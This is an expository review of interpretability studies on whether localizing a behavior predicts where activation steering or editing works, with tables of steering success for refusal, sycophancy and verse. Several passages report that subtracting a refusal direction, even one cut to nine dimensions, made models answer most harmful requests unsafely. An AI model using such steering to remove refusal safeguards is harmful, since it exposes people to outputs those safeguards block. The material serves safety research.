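Even when localization methods agree, their results may not predict where editing works. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing, a gradient method and MLP ablation closely agreed on where both models recall facts. Across layers, the tracing results correlated with editing success at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where editing also worked well in many layers with low tracing scores. The high correlation in LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it was calculated across layers, while their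 −0.13 was calculated across individual facts at one layer.

### Why location and editability differ

Whether an edit succeeds depends on how much it can change a component's contribution, but patching measures only the current contribution. Suppose the refusal gap on a harmful request is +5, with all of it coming from layer 10 and none from layer 20. Patching would attribute the whole gap to layer 10, but a vector that lowers the gap by 6 would make the model comply if added at either layer.

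Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation for facts, in which many layers could store a fact and some of them happen to store it. An edit at one layer can then override information that other layers have added to the residual stream. They leave this as a hypothesis because layers depend on the right input from earlier ones and are not freely interchangeable.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness. They repeated the experiment in which Li, Patel and colleagues made a model more truthful by shifting the activations of 16 attention heads chosen with probes. In Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, shifting the chosen heads along the difference in means worked much better than doing the same to random sets of 16.

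That comparison favors the selected heads because the probes and the steering vectors come from the same activations, so a head with a poor probe also tends to get a noisy vector. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With trained edits, the selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but so did many random sets. They then trained edits for 24 randomly chosen single heads. Five matched the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

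The trained edits are less local than they appear. Each adds a vector through the chosen heads but sets its strength from the outputs of every head in the layer, so an edit to a random head can use information that other heads carry. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what any single head represents, but it still shows that a successful edit does not identify where a behavior sits.

A behavior can also be well located but hard to steer. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studied plus and minus sign errors in otherwise correct mathematics. In five models, the wrong sign's lead over the right one usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers. Subtracting a single "sign direction" flipped 13 of 14 held-out errors of one type in Llama-3.3-70B. In Phi-4, where the location was at least as clear, it flipped as few as 4% of errors.

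Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since about 15 layers in Phi-4 write the sign. But the wrong sign's median lead in Phi-4 was also 17.8 logits, several times larger than in the other models. An intervention that lowered the lead by 10 logits in every model would flip the sign where the lead was 5 but not where it was 17.8. Measuring the change in the lead as well as the number of flips would help separate these explanations.

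Steering heads chosen by probe accuracy can make a model perform worse. In *COMPASS* (2026), steering the heads that best predicted whether an answer would be correct lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a mathematics test from 40.8% to 23.6%. Steering heads chosen by their effect on the next token's scores raised accuracy in three models. Results also depend on the type of component. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, steering along probe directions reduced sycophancy most in attention heads, while steering MLPs sometimes performed worse than the baseline.

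### Choosing heads for refusal, sycophancy and verse

*Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of choosing attention heads to steer. The figures here come from the first version, dated February 2026, which the researchers revised in April.

They built 50 pairs of prompts for each of three behaviors:

- **Refusal:** the two prompts differ in one token, and the model helps with one and refuses the other.
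- **Sycophancy:** the user asks for a critique of a haiku and claims either to love it or to hate it.
- **Verse:** the system prompt asks for an answer in prose or in verse.

The models were Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B, all chat models trained with direct preference optimization.

They ranked heads by activation patching, attribution patching, knockouts (ablations of single heads) or probe accuracy, or picked them at random. The metric is the likelihood of the contrast response relative to the original, measured over whole responses of about 128 tokens instead of the first token. Like Merrill and Srivastava's metric, it also raises the scores of heads that affect the exact wording of the recorded response.

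Sankaranarayanan and colleagues then steered the chosen heads in three ways. They added the difference between average activations on the two kinds of prompt, overwrote the heads with the average contrast activation, or trained a small edit with the ReFT method. They tried ten steering strengths and twelve shares of heads, from 1% to 100%. Across five selection methods, three models and three behaviors, they ran 16,200 experiments in total.

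A steered response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the top score for the target behavior, relevance and fluency. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 82% to 95% of examples, depending on the question.

The table gives success rates averaged over all strengths and shares of heads. The rows for single behaviors and steering methods are averages of the rates the paper lists for each model.

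| Average over | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Knockouts | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Verse | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Adding the difference | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Overwriting with the average | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Trained edit | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
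| Everything | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

On refusal, steering heads chosen by either patching method succeeded nearly twice as often as steering random ones. The advantage was much smaller on sycophancy, where steering a random 3% of heads was enough for complete success at some strengths, so success on that task is little evidence of where sycophancy is located.

These averages include many unsuitable settings, so they measure how reliably a choice of heads works across settings, rather than its best performance. With the best settings, adding the difference to fewer than 10% of heads succeeded in at least 94% of cases for every model and behavior except refusal in SOLAR, where the success rate was 64%.

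The low average for knockouts comes from two of the three steering methods. Heads chosen by knockouts did better than those chosen by probes when the researchers added the difference vector, but did worst when the researchers overwrote the heads' output. This may be because knockouts also select heads that every fluent answer needs. Adding a vector keeps those heads' usual output, while overwriting removes it. Redundancy can hide important heads from knockouts, but that alone doesn't explain why the result depends on the steering method.

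Probes had the highest success rate in five of the 27 combinations of model, behavior and steering method. Two of these were on refusal in OLMo, where probes scored 0.58 against 0.55 for both patching methods when the researchers added the difference, and 0.31 against 0.24 with trained edits. The other three all involved overwriting. On verse in Qwen, for example, probes scored 0.45 and activation patching 0.20.

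Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report that both patching methods beat probes and random choice overall, with *p* < 0.001. This p-value overstates the certainty because the test treats 3,240 settings as independent observations, although many differ only slightly in strength or number of heads.

The choice of heads mattered less when the researchers trained the edits. At least one of the three causal methods significantly beat a baseline in 94% of comparisons when they added the difference, but in only 44% when they used trained edits. Wang and Veitch's results on truthfulness fit this pattern: randomly chosen heads did as well as selected ones only with trained edits.

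### Steering every head, and new prompts

Selecting heads was unnecessary for some models and behaviors, because adding the difference to every head at its normal strength worked about as well as steering selected heads more strongly. Steering every head sometimes made answers less fluent or relevant, but at low strength it lowered MMLU scores only slightly. The methods that found the smallest effective sets of heads tended to lower those scores most, perhaps because a few heads must be steered more strongly to change the behavior.

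Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tested the best settings on other datasets, with 300 prompts from each. The success rate was 40% to 80% for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse and only 10% to 30% for sycophancy. The sycophancy heads may respond mainly to whether the user loves or hates a poem, in which case steering them would help little with other kinds of flattery or with factual disagreement.

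The refusal figures may also overstate how often the model withheld help. The judge scored whether each steered answer showed more hesitation than the original, so a response could count as a success even if the model hesitated and then answered the request. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that this happened in several responses.

### Equal success with possibly different heads

Activation patching and attribution patching both averaged 0.40, which supports using attribution patching to choose heads for steering, since it takes less compute. The equal averages don't show that the two methods choose the same heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues do not report how much the two selections overlap, and two separate sets of heads could steer a model equally well if more than one set produces the behavior or if steering works at many places in the model.

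Methods with equal averages can also score differently in particular cases. Attribution patching scored 0.45 on verse in OLMo with trained edits, compared with 0.43 for random heads and 0.33 for activation patching. On refusal in the same setup, random heads scored slightly higher than both patching methods.

Researchers could easily report how many heads both methods chose. Qwen1.5-14B has 1,600 heads according to its published dimensions, so a 5% selection contains 80, and two random selections would share about four. Researchers could then steer only the heads that both methods chose, and compare the results with those from steering equal numbers of heads that only one method chose. If all these sets worked equally well, the steering results would give no reason to prefer one method's account of where the behavior sits.

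### Choosing dimensions of a refusal vector

*What Drives Representation Steering?* tested which parts of a steering vector matter by setting many dimensions of the refusal direction to zero before steering three models with it. One rule kept the dimensions where the average gradient of the metric was largest. Another multiplied that gradient by the vector's value in each dimension, as integrated gradients does. The paper calls these rules "activation patching-based", but both use gradient estimates instead of patching dimensions one at a time.

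The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests received an unsafe answer when the researchers subtracted the shortened vector. Subtracting the full vector led to 80 unsafe answers in Gemma-2-2B, 85 in Llama-3.2-3B and 83 in Qwen3-8B. Without steering, no model gave more than 4.

| Model | Dimensions removed | Kept by gradient | Kept by gradient × value | Kept by largest value | Kept at random |
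|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 84% | 77 | 77 | 61 | 12 |
| | 95% | 60 | 76 | 18 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% | 84 | 78 | 80 | 59 |
| | 96% | 83 | 80 | 67 | 22 |
| | 99.7% | 76 | 52 | 9 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88% | 80 | 80 | 78 | 50 |
| | 97% | 73 | 79 | 59 | 15 |

Both gradient rules did far better than choosing dimensions at random, and neither was consistently better than the other. Random choice is a weak control because removing dimensions also shortens the vector. Keeping a random 16% of the dimensions leaves about 40% of the vector's length if the values are spread evenly.

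Keeping the largest values is a better control because it preserves the most length for a given number of dimensions. It worked almost as well as the gradient rules at moderate levels but fell behind when few dimensions remained. The gradients therefore identify useful dimensions that selecting by size alone would miss.

At this strength in Llama, subtracting a vector with only nine of its 3,072 dimensions left still produced unsafe answers to 76 of the 100 requests. But adding those nine dimensions led the model to refuse fewer than 5% of harmless requests, compared with 97% for the full vector.

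Two vectors can also point in very different directions yet act through mostly the same parts of a model. In the same paper, two more refusal vectors were trained in each of Gemma and Llama, and the three vectors in each model had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. Integrated gradients was then used to find the connections that carried each vector's effect. About a tenth of the connections after the steering layer recovered 85% of the effect, and the sets for different vectors shared roughly 90% of the connections in the smaller set.

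A set of components found with one steering vector also carried most of another vector's effect, while random sets twice as large carried less than a tenth of that effect. This is good evidence that these vectors share a pathway, although all three acted at the same layer. The result does not show whether that layer is the best place to steer.

### Testing a small intervention first

A weak trial intervention may predict the effects of steering better than a localization score does. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tried to predict the effects of steering individual stored facts in three base models. Localization scores added little, and the response to a weak intervention was the best predictor of the effects at other strengths. The predictions reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83 on new facts.

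Localization can still reduce how much of a model engineers need to change. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of how to correct AI agents' failures, fine-tuned only the located layers of a Qwen model, changing 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. The model did slightly worse on the main measure but kept more of its existing abilities. The benefits varied across five model families, and the depth at which causal effects peaked did not predict where local fine-tuning would work.
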